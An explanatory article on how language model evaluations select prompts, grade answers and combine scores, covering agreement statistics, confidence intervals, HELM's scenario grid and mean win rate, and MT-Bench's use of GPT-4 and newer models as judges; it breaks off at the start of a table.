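# How language model evaluations choose prompts, grade answers and predict quality

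## What makes up an evaluation of a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Nobody can tell what it can do by reading its code, so people test it by sending it requests (prompts) and grading the answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and a fixed way of grading the answers, which lets people compare models. An evaluation framework is the whole procedure for choosing prompts, running models, grading answers and combining the grades. AI companies publish the scores when they release a model, customers use them to choose a model, and governments use them to assess risks.

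*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, divides an evaluation into three stages: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. A finer division has five steps: choosing prompts, generating answers, grading them, combining the grades, and drawing a conclusion about the model.

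Suppose someone wants to know how well a model handles ordinary requests like this one. A woman tells a chatbot that she takes ibuprofen for her back and that her doctor has just prescribed a tablet for high blood pressure, and she asks whether she can take both. A good answer would tell her that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken the tablet's effect, that taking it with some blood pressure drugs can harm the kidneys, and that a pharmacist can suggest another painkiller.

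### Choosing the prompts

The evaluator first has to decide what to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls this the measurement construct and asks evaluators to define it precisely before they run anything. Here the construct might be "giving safe advice about medicines to people without medical training". Prompts that fit it could come from several places:

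- Exam questions, for instance from a medical licensing test. Examiners wrote them for people, so they come with an answer key and often a human pass mark. But patients do not talk like exams, and many exam questions are on the web, where they can slip into a model's training data (contamination).
- Researchers, who can write questions aimed at one narrow ability. The questions then reflect the researchers' own idea of what matters.
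- Hired experts. A pharmacist can write a realistic case and also say what a good answer contains. This is expensive, so the sets tend to be small.
- Logs of real users. These contain what people actually ask, in their own words. They also contain private information, and nobody has written down the right answers.
- Model-written text, which costs very little and never runs out, but which carries the habits of the model that wrote it into the test.

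Exam format alone can make a large difference to a model's score. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models on medical exam questions with and without the answer options, and mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the options were removed. The woman with the ibuprofen offers no options, so the lower figure is closer to her situation. The drop probably exaggerates the effect of the format, though, because some exam questions have no single right answer without the options. The study also tested for contamination by showing models only the options and asking for the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four. Their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, which is evidence against memorization as the main explanation for their scores, though a model may have seen a question and still fail to reproduce it.

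Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU, a benchmark that draws on human exams and has four options per question, it reached 39%, where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, including extra wrong ones written by GPT-4 Turbo, it reached 41%, where guessing gives 10%. The style of the machine-written options helped the small model rule them out. These figures show how much a benchmark allows such shortcuts, but a model that sees the whole question need not use them, so they may contribute little to its score.

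### Generating the answers

Next the evaluator sends every prompt to every model and saves the replies. The evaluator has to choose the instructions around the prompt, the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words), the reasoning effort (how long the model works on a problem before it answers) and the company that hosts the model. According to the International Network, the same model can have materially different capabilities on two hosts, and answers vary between runs even at a temperature of zero. The warning about kidneys might appear in one reply and be missing from the next. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites several studies in which paraphrasing a prompt, or changing a name in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically.

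How much to standardize these conditions depends on the evaluation's purpose. An evaluator who wants to know what a particular user would get should copy the conditions under which she uses the chatbot. One who wants to know the most a model can do may adapt the prompt to each model, but should do so using different items from those used for the final score. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result.

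### Grading them

Four kinds of grading cover most evaluations, and many frameworks combine them.

| Kind of grading | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A program compares the answer with a key | Cheap, fast, the same every time | Breaks down where many answers are correct |
| Human preference | A person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt (a pairwise comparison) | Needs no key and records what people like | People can like an answer that is wrong |
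| Model judge | A language model grades the answers of other models | Handles free text at low cost | Makes errors of its own, such as favoring longer answers |
| Rubric | A person or a model checks the answer against a written list of criteria | Shows where an answer fell short | Misses anything that its writers left off the list |

Exact match doesn't work for the ibuprofen reply, which could be correct in thousands of wordings. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that if a task has several legitimate answers and the key holds only one, picked at random, then models' scores from two separate runs cannot agree perfectly. The evaluator could turn the request into a multiple-choice question about which painkiller interferes with blood pressure drugs, but that would test whether the model can recognize the fact among the options.

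Asking the woman which of two replies she prefers has a different drawback, which is that she doesn't know the answer herself. A rubric seems the best fit here. It might give points for mentioning the effect on blood pressure and for sending her to a pharmacist, and deduct points for telling her to stop taking the tablet. A pharmacist could use it to grade a hundred replies, or a model judge could use it to grade a hundred thousand. The International Network wants evaluators to check any automated grader against human judgments on a representative sample. It also warns that automation in general draws evaluators toward abilities that a machine can score easily and away from the ones they care about.

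### Do the graders agree?

Checking a grader means comparing its verdicts with someone else's. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It can flatter, because two graders will agree on some items by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a pharmacist and a model judge both label the same set of replies "safe" or "unsafe". Each uses the two labels equally often, and they agree on 85% of the replies. If they had labeled at random, both would have chosen "safe" for a quarter of the replies and "unsafe" for another quarter, so their chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, which means they achieved 70% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

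Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) compared model judges with people who had looked for writing flaws in university exam questions. Most questions lacked the flaw being checked for, so a dummy judge that always answered "not flawed" agreed with the people 93% of the time, but its kappa was 0. GPT-5 agreed with them 87% of the time but had a kappa of 0.30, because it found some of the flaws.

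Many papers describe a kappa above 0.41 as "moderate" and one above 0.61 as "substantial". Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, objects that these labels come from behavioral science with human raters and have no special authority for AI systems. Kappa also assumes that the same two graders scored every item. Other statistics, such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, allow the graders to change from item to item. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected figure. He picked the papers to illustrate known problems, so the share across the field could be lower.

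Chance-corrected agreement can also be used to compare grading methods. Chandak and colleagues did this with Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, on hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Multiple-choice grading reached an agreement of only 0.26 with the program, mostly because it gave the tested model credit for problems that the model could not solve without the options. A large model judge reached 0.72 when it had to decide by itself whether an answer was right. The same judge reached 0.98 when the researchers gave it the correct answer and asked only whether the tested model's answer matched. Giving the judge the correct answer is therefore worthwhile when one exists. The ibuprofen request has no single reference answer, so its graders have to use a rubric.

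### Combining the grades

Most scores are averages, but there are several ways to combine a model's results. Suppose the model answers the ibuprofen prompt five times and three of the answers are good. The prompt's score is 0.6 if we take the mean and 1 if we require a majority of good answers. It is also 1 under pass@5, which requires only one good answer in five. If all five answers must be good, the score is 0, and this may well be the score to use for advice about medicines.

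Any score also depends on which prompts happened to be in the test. If a model does well on 70 of 100 prompts, another 100 of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random draw from all the prompts that the evaluator could have used. For answers graded right or wrong, the standard error of a score p from n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side:

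- With 100 prompts, the standard error of a 70% score is about 4.6 points, so the margin is about 9 points either way, from 61% to 79%.
- With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 1.4 points and the margin about 2.8 points, from roughly 67% to 73%.

Using ten times as many prompts shrinks the margin of error by a factor of only about three. If two models each answer a separate set of 100 prompts, a score of 74% is not clearly better than a score of 70%.

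The standard error formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but often they are not. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was about three times as large once he accounted for this grouping. Comparing two models question by question on the same prompts removes much of the noise from the difference between their scores, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. By Miller's formula, it removes half of the variance of the difference if the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5.

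Whether this kind of margin is right depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is more uncertain. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, notes that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population.

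Readers of a leaderboard often care more about the order of the models than about their scores. Rank correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how similarly two tests order the same models. One version, Kendall's tau, takes the number of pairs of models that the tests order alike, subtracts the number they order differently, and divides by the total number of pairs. Nine models make 36 pairs, so if two tests disagree about a single pair, tau is (35 − 1)/36, or 0.94. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, adjusting for the length of answers lowered nine models' scores by 12 to 15 points but didn't change their order, so tau between the original and adjusted scores was 1.00. A high tau is easier to get when there are few models and they differ widely in quality, and it doesn't show whether the best model is good enough.

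### Drawing a conclusion about the model

In the last step, evaluators use a number to support a claim, such as "this model gives safe advice about medicines". How strongly the number supports the claim depends on three properties of the test.

Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated with new runs or other graders. Kappa and the standard error both help assess it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where, as Kearns explains, researchers study things they cannot observe directly, such as personality traits. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, applies the idea to language models and says that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading if construct validity is low. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts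 an outcome outside the test.

A test can be reliable and have very little construct validity. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the X-rays from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, and trained a small text-only model on the public training questions. On test questions it had not seen, this model scored higher than all the leading models in the comparison and more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. Repeating the test with this model should give much the same high score each time, but the score would reflect cues in the wording of the questions and patterns in the benchmark. A high score on this benchmark is therefore possible without any ability to read an X-ray. The comparison with radiologists is not evidence that the model is the better doctor, because the radiologists had not trained on thousands of ReXVQA questions.

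The problem also affected models that were not built to exploit it. When Asadi and colleagues withheld the images from six image benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. Some of that accuracy is legitimate, since certain questions include a written case history, and some would come from guessing.

Predictive validity needs evidence from outside the test. For the ibuprofen request, that evidence might be a finding that people who consulted higher-scoring models made fewer mistakes with their medicines. Such evidence is scarce. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of commonsense tests, describes the relationship between academic benchmark scores and practical usefulness as still relatively unmapped. Some papers also use the term for something easier to show. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), it means the correlation between models' ranks on a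 test and their ranks on cases outside it. The least demanding version takes those cases from the same benchmark, and the paper regards success on it as uninformative.

A real correlation between a benchmark's scores and outside results can arise largely because models that are strong in general tend to do well on most tests and in most uses. A medicines benchmark could therefore predict good advice about medicines while measuring little more than general ability. For this reason, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* also considers incremental validity, which is whether a benchmark's scores add any information to what general measures of capability already provide.

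## HELM and testing many tasks under the same conditions

By 2022 developers had published scores for dozens of language models, but it was hard to tell which model was better because each developer had picked its own tests. A team at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) reviewed the datasets used to test more than 40 models. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no test datasets in common. The team knew of no public results for several other models, including Yandex's YaLM. A shared dataset didn't guarantee a fair comparison either. On HellaSwag, where a model has to pick the most sensible continuation of a short passage, some developers had first trained their model on the task, while others had only put a few examples in the prompt.

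Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), dealt with this by running the tests themselves. They gave 30 models from 12 organizations the same 16 core tests with the same prompts. Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of these tests, or about three of the sixteen, and HELM raised this to 96.0%. The remaining 4% were missing because of technical problems, such as models that could not supply the probabilities some tests need. The size of the increase depends partly on which tests the team chose, since a developer who had used sixteen other datasets would have had zero coverage. The lack of overlap between T5 and the Anthropic model does not depend on that choice.

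The full evaluation, including 26 more specialized tests, took 17.4 million queries, about $38,000 in fees to AI companies and some 19,500 hours of computing on graphics chips.

### A grid of scenarios and metrics

HELM's basic unit is the scenario, a use of a language model defined by its task, domain and language. One scenario is answering English questions that people typed into Google. Liang and colleagues chose tasks from the topics of a large conference on language processing, keeping those that ordinary users would meet directly. This gave them sixteen scenarios: nine for question answering, two for finding relevant passages, two for summarization, and one each for judging the sentiment of film reviews, detecting toxic comments and sorting texts into miscellaneous categories. All are in English, and none is an open-ended conversation.

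"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) drew its metrics from the qualities that AI conferences list as research areas. It kept mainly those that an outsider can measure without knowing how a model works inside or who will use it. This ruled out explainability, privacy and user experience, among others, and left seven categories.

| Metric | What it measures in HELM |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How good the answers are by the usual measure for the scenario, such as exact match, or word overlap with a reference answer |
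| Calibration | Whether the probabilities that a model gives its answers match how often it is right |
| Robustness | Accuracy when the input contains typos, odd capitals and similar small changes, counting the worst result for each item |
| Fairness | Accuracy when the input is in another dialect or mentions people of another race or gender, again counting the worst result; also accuracy by group, where the data identify groups |
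| Bias | How unevenly the model's own text mentions different groups or links them to stereotyped terms, such as occupations |
| Toxicity | The share of the model's texts that an automatic detector, Perspective API, labels toxic |
| Efficiency | The energy and carbon that training took, and the time the model needs to answer |

If a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 answers a 70% probability of being right, about 700 of them should be right. HELM measures calibration by sorting a model's answers into ten groups by probability and averaging the gaps between the predicted and actual success rates. Its bias score measures how far a model's use of male and female words is from an even split. If the model's texts contain five male words and two female ones, the shares are 5/7 and 2/7, each 0.214 away from one half, so the score is 0.214. A score of zero would mean equal mention. Unlike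 fairness, bias in this sense doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct.

HELM's 16 scenarios and seven metrics make 112 possible pairs, and the team measured 98 of them. Most of the remaining pairs would make no sense to measure. For instance, a model that replies only with the letter of an option can't write anything toxic.

Accuracy, robustness and fairness were closely correlated across models in HELM, so the simple typo and dialect tests mostly repeated the accuracy ranking. There were exceptions. The score of TNLG v2, a very large model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, fell from 72.6% to 38.9% on questions about stories when the team altered the text. Calibration was harder to predict from accuracy, which made it worth measuring separately. More accurate models were better calibrated on a set of elementary science questions but worse calibrated on HellaSwag.

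### From a dataset item to a prompt

Most of the models in HELM were trained only to continue text. Given a bare question, such a model might continue with another question. HELM therefore shows it what an answer looks like. For an anatomy item from MMLU, the prompt has four parts:

1. An instruction: "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about anatomy."
2. Five worked examples, each with a question, four lettered options and the correct letter.
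3. The test question, which asks for the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state, with four options, including homeostasis.
4. The word "Answer:", after which the model has to add a letter.

A program then compares the letter with the key. The temperature is zero, and the same five examples precede every question in the scenario. The result therefore depends on which five the evaluators draw, so Liang and colleagues repeated each run three times with different draws. The results varied a lot for some scenarios.

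For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can also attach each option to the question separately and count the one the model gives the highest probability as the model's answer. The options never appear together in a prompt, and the model does not have to produce a letter.

### How much wording and format change the scores

The choice between these layouts can greatly change a model's score. Meta's OPT, with 175 billion parameters, scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when it saw each option separately and without worked examples, which put it among the most accurate models. It scored 30.2%, close to guessing, when it saw all the options together after five examples. The number of examples also changed, so the layout may not explain the whole gap. But the model's knowledge was the same in both runs, and a reader who saw only the second score would have underestimated it.

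All the models that the team examined were sensitive to the format of the prompt and to the choice and number of examples. The best format also differed from model to model, so using the same one for every model can put some at a disadvantage. T0++, for example, got five worked examples like all the others, although its developers had designed it to work without any. Letting each developer choose the prompt instead makes scores harder to compare. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gives the example of Google's Gemini Ultra, which scored 90.04% on MMLU with an elaborate prompting method and 83.7% with simple prompting. A table that mixed the two kinds of score would rank models partly by the effort that went into their prompts.

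Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) found in *HELM Lite*, a smaller version of the benchmark, that assistants such as GPT-4 tended to surround correct answers with chatty sentences, and the scoring program marked them down for it. Adding a line to the prompt that told these models to follow the format of the examples only partly helped. GPT-4 Turbo finished below the older GPT-4 because it followed the instructions less well. Liang and colleagues defend the penalty because format matters when another program has to read the answer. That is reasonable for software, but it makes the score a poor guide for people who read the answers themselves.

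According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, teaching material on training models with human feedback, evaluators had moved to prompts without worked examples by early 2025, and such examples are now very rare in tests of models trained as assistants. The choice of examples therefore matters much less than it did. Format still matters, as Nananukul and Kejriwal's test of medical exam questions without answer options shows, but for a different reason. Removing the options makes a question harder, whereas OPT failed on a format that people find easy.

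Newer models also create new problems for standardization. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) switched off "thinking", the reasoning that some models do before they answer, and left out models whose thinking could not be switched off. This kept the conditions equal, but it excluded models that people might well want to use and tested others in a weaker mode than their users may choose.

### Mean win rate

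With the grid filled in, HELM needed a way to rank the models. Simply averaging the accuracy column is doubtful, because it mixes exact match with word overlap and other measures, and a value of 0.3 can be poor on one scale and good on another. HELM uses the mean win rate instead. On each scenario, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that it beats:

win rate = (number of other models with a lower score) / (number of other models)

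A model's mean win rate is the share of other models it beats in each scenario, averaged over the scenarios. A model that always came first would get 1, and one that won as often as it lost would get 0.5. In 2022 OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had the highest mean win rate for accuracy, at more than 0.9.

Only the order of the models within each scenario counts, so the units no longer matter. But the result now depends on which models are compared, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge in *HELM Lite*. The invented scores below show how the choice of models can affect the result.

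| Scenario | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 80 | 78 | 60 |
| Legal questions | 75 | 73 | 55 |
| Arithmetic | 90 | 88 | 70 |
| Translation | 50 | 62 | 56 |
| Questions about stories | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Mean win rate, A and B only | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| Mean win rate, all three | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Mean score | 71.0 | 74.2 | 61.2 |

Adding a model to HELM's comparison can change which of two other models ranks higher when they are ranked by mean win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins across scenarios. Suppose A beats B on three of five scenarios, so A leads by 0.6 to 0.4. A third model, C, is then added, and it scores below both on the three scenarios A won and between them on the other two. A now wins 6 of 10 comparisons, so it stays at 0.6. B beats C on all five scenarios, which raises its win rate to 0.7 and puts it ahead of A, although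 neither model's answers have changed.

The table also shows that the win rate ignores margins. A wins three times by 2 points and loses twice, by 12 and 10 points. The mean score reflects these margins, and B has the higher mean whether or not C is included.

### From HELM Lite to HELM Capabilities and MedHELM

HELM Lite kept the mean win rate but dropped most of the grid. Liang and colleagues ran each test once instead of three times. They removed the typo and dialect tests because the results had closely followed accuracy, and the retrieval scenario because of its cost. They also dropped calibration because outsiders could no longer get probabilities from many newer models. They added questions from US medical licensing exams, legal tasks and translation. This left ten scenarios and a single kind of metric, accuracy. Losing calibration is the most serious of these cuts, because the 2022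 results had shown that accuracy was not a substitute for it.

A later leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, covers general ability. The framework's datasets have also changed. The documentation in Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* gives the examples of MMLU-Pro, GPQA (difficult science questions), IFEval (instructions a program can check for compliance) and WildBench, which draws on requests from real chatbot users and uses a model judge. HELM Arabic also uses a model judge for one of its seven benchmarks, which asks for free-text answers based on a passage. The other six are designed to work without one.

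HELM Arabic ranks models by their mean score, as does HELM Long Context, which Stanford CRFM released in September 2025 to test models on very long inputs. A model's mean score does not depend on the other models in the table, but using it brings back the problem of combining tasks scored on different scales. HELM Long Context averages five tasks. The eleven models score between 0.56 and 0.88 on answering questions from a set of passages, but only between 0.11 and 0.176 on summarizing novels, because the word-overlap measure gives every model a low score. Question answering can therefore add up to 0.064 to the gap between two models' means, while summarization can add at most 0.013. Llama 4 Scout scored highest on summarization but finished eighth overall.

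The two formulas rank the models differently on the same results. By mean score, GPT-4.1 mini is second with 0.530 and Llama 4 Maverick is fifth with 0.519. By mean win rate, counting a tie as half a win, Maverick is second with 0.72 and GPT-4.1 mini is fifth with 0.65. GPT-4.1 is first by both. With only 100 items per task, the 0.011 difference in mean score is probably within sampling error, so neither ordering of the two models is very reliable.

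MedHELM applies the framework to medicine. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* explains that the team built it because a review in the journal JAMA had found that only 5% of evaluations used real patient data and most relied on exam questions. The team worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 tasks in 22 subcategories, ranging from treatment planning and clinical notes to patient education and scheduling. This follows the top-down approach of the original HELM, but starts from doctors' work instead of conference topics. The team then assembled 37 evaluations that together cover every subcategory.

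Many of these tasks, such as writing a note about a patient's visit, have no single right answer. For these, MedHELM uses a jury of several language models, which grade each answer against criteria from experts. The project still used win rates to compare nine models, and DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini led with 66%. This is not comparable with the 90% win rate of text-davinci-002 in 2022, when the opponents included many small models that were easy to beat.

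Stanford's CRFM put HELM into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Its *Maintenance Mode Policy* says that the maintainers can no longer actively support research collaborations and will publish new versions as needed. The code remains open source, so researchers can still rerun the published tests, but the leaderboards may not keep up with new models.

### What breadth adds, and what the average means

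The best argument for testing many tasks comes from individual models' results on individual tasks. In 2022, text-davinci-002 won more than nine in ten of its accuracy comparisons. But when the task was to screen papers for a systematic review, it was right only 40.8% of the time, while several other models reached 97.5%. Anyone who chose a model for that task by overall ranking would have chosen badly. Testing many tasks also produced results that nobody had looked for. On questions about stories, the same model scored 74.4%, compared with 67.4% for the best earlier system the HELM team knew of, although both the model and the dataset had been available to everyone.

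A score on one benchmark can estimate how a model would do on more questions of the same kind. It is unclear what an average over HELM's sixteen core scenarios estimates, because they are not a random sample from any population of tasks. Liang and colleagues chose them to cover many kinds of use, not to reflect how often people need each one. Nine of the sixteen are question answering, which gives that task 56% of the weight. Two more are summarization sets on which the automatic scores largely failed to reflect differences in quality that the team had observed. The mean win rate makes it possible to combine scores measured in different units, but it still weights every scenario equally.

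The weights matter less when some models are much stronger than others at nearly everything. The same models' rankings on HELM Long Context and HELM Capabilities had a rank correlation of 0.90, though the two test different abilities. An average is probably good enough to separate strong models from weak ones but too crude to choose between close competitors. The correlation is not evidence of predictive validity, however, because it only relates one set of tests to another.

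Models tested under the same conditions may still differ in whether they saw the questions during training. HELM's test sets are public, so models can be trained on them. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes "cheating" models that researchers deliberately trained on HELM Lite's test sets.

For a user with a particular need, the relevant part of the grid is more useful than the overall rank. The original HELM had little that was relevant to the ibuprofen request, and HELM Lite had medical exam questions. The closest match is MedHELM's category for communication with patients, but the result would depend on how well the jury of models grades advice.

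## MT-Bench and grading by a language model

MedHELM's jury uses a method that spread after 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues at UC Berkeley and four other institutions tested whether GPT-4 could replace human graders in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had noticed that people strongly preferred chatbots to the raw models they were built from, although benchmarks such as MMLU and HELM gave the two similar scores. For example, they compared LLaMA-13B, a raw model, with Vicuna-13B, which they made by training LLaMA on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Both models correctly explain what happens to the money supply when the US central bank buys bonds. But when the user asks for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA repeats phrases about the money supply, while Vicuna explains the effects on interest rates, prices and jobs.

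### Eighty questions, each with a follow-up

The researchers wrote 80 questions for MT-Bench, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information, reasoning, math, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. Each question has two turns. The model answers the first and then gets a follow-up in the same conversation.

In one writing question, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii. In the follow-up, it has to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A, which means keeping the content while following a new rule. In a math question, the model is given f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and has to find f(2), which is 0. In the follow-up, it has to find an x that makes f(x) = 0. A model that got the first part right already has the answer, while one that got it wrong has to solve a cubic equation, so an early mistake can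 lose points on both parts.

The follow-up is the same whatever the model replied. A real user who got a bad Hawaii post would probably complain instead of asking for sentences that start with A. The conversations are also short, at two turns, and later tests such as MT-Bench-101 use longer ones.

### Three ways to grade

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads the question and two answers, writes a short explanation, and chooses the first answer, the second or a tie. Its instructions are to consider helpfulness, accuracy, depth and similar qualities, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer from 1 to 10. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also includes a reference solution, which is mainly useful for math and reasoning.

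Pairwise comparison is better at picking up small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. The team therefore had GPT-4 grade answers one at a time and averaged the 160 grades (80 questions with two turns each) to get each model's MT-Bench score. But different judges may use the scale differently, so an 8 from one may not be equivalent to an 8 from another.

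To grade the second turn, the team tried putting each turn in a separate prompt, but GPT-4 sometimes misidentified who had written what. In one case the user had asked for a plan for "your second example", and GPT-4 marked down a correct plan because it had used the second example from the other model's reply. Showing both conversations in full greatly reduced the problem.

Training LLaMA-7B on only 3,000 conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95, but its MMLU score only from 35.2 to 37.3. The model may have become much more useful. However, the team had picked the conversations from ones that GPT-4 had generated, so the model learned to write like GPT-4, which then graded it. The MT-Bench score is useful only if GPT-4 prefers the same answers that people do.

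### How GPT-4 compared with human graders

To check this, Zheng and colleagues had six models answer all the questions, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who each judged at least 20 questions. The graders saw two anonymous answers at a time and voted after each turn. They cast about 3,000 votes, and LMSYS (2023), the group that runs the project, published a set of 3,300. GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders. The table gives agreement rates for the first turn.

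| Who is compared | Ties left out | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Two random graders | 50% | 33% |

The best-known figure, 85% agreement, leaves out comparisons in which the person or GPT-4 called a tie, or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. These make up more than a third of all comparisons, and the vote counts imply that GPT-4 and the people agreed on only about a third of them. They mostly agreed about clear winners but usually not about which answers were equally good. Corrected for chance, agreement is 0.70 without ties and (0.66 − 0.33) / 0.67 = 0.49 with them.

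GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other, but this doesn't make it the better judge, because a judge that follows the majority gets a higher agreement rate than the people themselves. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, while a judge that answers A agrees with two of the three people.

Agreement also varied widely around the average. GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time when the models were closely matched, and nearly always when they were very unequal. The models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so many of the comparisons were easier than a choice between two leading models.

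Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors ask their own questions and choose between two anonymous models. GPT-4 agreed with the voters 87% of the time when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included. This is some evidence of predictive validity, since GPT-4 matched the choices of ordinary users about as well as those of graduate students. But the votes only measure which answers people prefer, not whether the answers are right.

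*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reanalyzed the 761 MT-Bench comparisons that had at least two human votes. GPT-4 matched the majority of the human votes in 67% of cases, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.396. Alpha among the human graders was only 0.478, so even a model that imitated a human grader perfectly would have a mediocre alpha.

### Position, length and arithmetic

Zheng and colleagues also tested for several ways judges might go wrong. To measure position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice and showed the two similar answers to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. When the verdict changed, it usually favored whichever answer came first. This test is hard because people might not be able to tell which answer was better either. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much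 weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent in 98.8% of cases. It was also far more consistent on math and coding (86%) than on the humanities (36%).

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested for length bias using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 reworded each list, and the reworded items were inserted before the original ones, which doubled the list's length without adding anything new. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

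GPT-4 could also misgrade arithmetic problems that it could solve. One question asks for the total price of some books, which is $280. GPT-4 answered correctly when asked directly, but when it graded an answer of $295, it added the prices as 100 + 90 + 90 = 295.

### Twenty-one newer judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran similar tests on 21 judges from nine developers, with the newest judge dating from March 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgments on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, running the judges at a temperature of zero. They switched off or restricted reasoning in models that reason before they answer, so these models may be better judges than they appear in the results.

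Norman and colleagues measured position bias by showing each pair of answers in both orders and calculating how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, where one position won about 69% of the time. Newer models were not always less biased. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083, compared with 0.045 for GPT-4o, which is almost two years older. Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992 between runs. A judge can be both biased and repeatable, since one that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless.

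Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011, and they conclude that the problem has shrunk a great deal since 2023. They are probably right that it has shrunk, because GPT-4 already resisted padding fairly well. But the correlations look too small. Alpaca, one of the weaker models in MT-Bench, learned from answers averaging 65 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Vicuna's training answers averaged several hundred. Good answers in MT-Bench therefore probably tend to be longer, and even an unbiased judge should show some correlation. Values of almost exactly zero for every judge suggest that the measure is missing something. Repeating the test with padded answers would be more convincing.

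### Does chance explain the low kappas?

On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people in 79–85% of comparisons, but their kappas were only 0.376 to 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the whole gap to chance agreement. They describe the three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) as balanced, which makes chance agreement about one third, and conclude that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

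The formula for kappa gives a different result. With chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. If there are no ties and chance agreement is one half, kappa is 0.70. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of 71%, which is impossible with balanced labels.

Ties are the likely explanation. The study's agreement rate leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them, so the two figures describe different sets of comparisons. The 2023 results fit this explanation, since 66% agreement with ties included gives a kappa of 0.49. RewardBench provides another check because it has no ties, only pairs with one better answer. If chance were the whole explanation, the reported kappas should match the formula on both benchmarks.

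| Judge | Benchmark | Agreement | Kappa if chance is 50% | Reported kappa |
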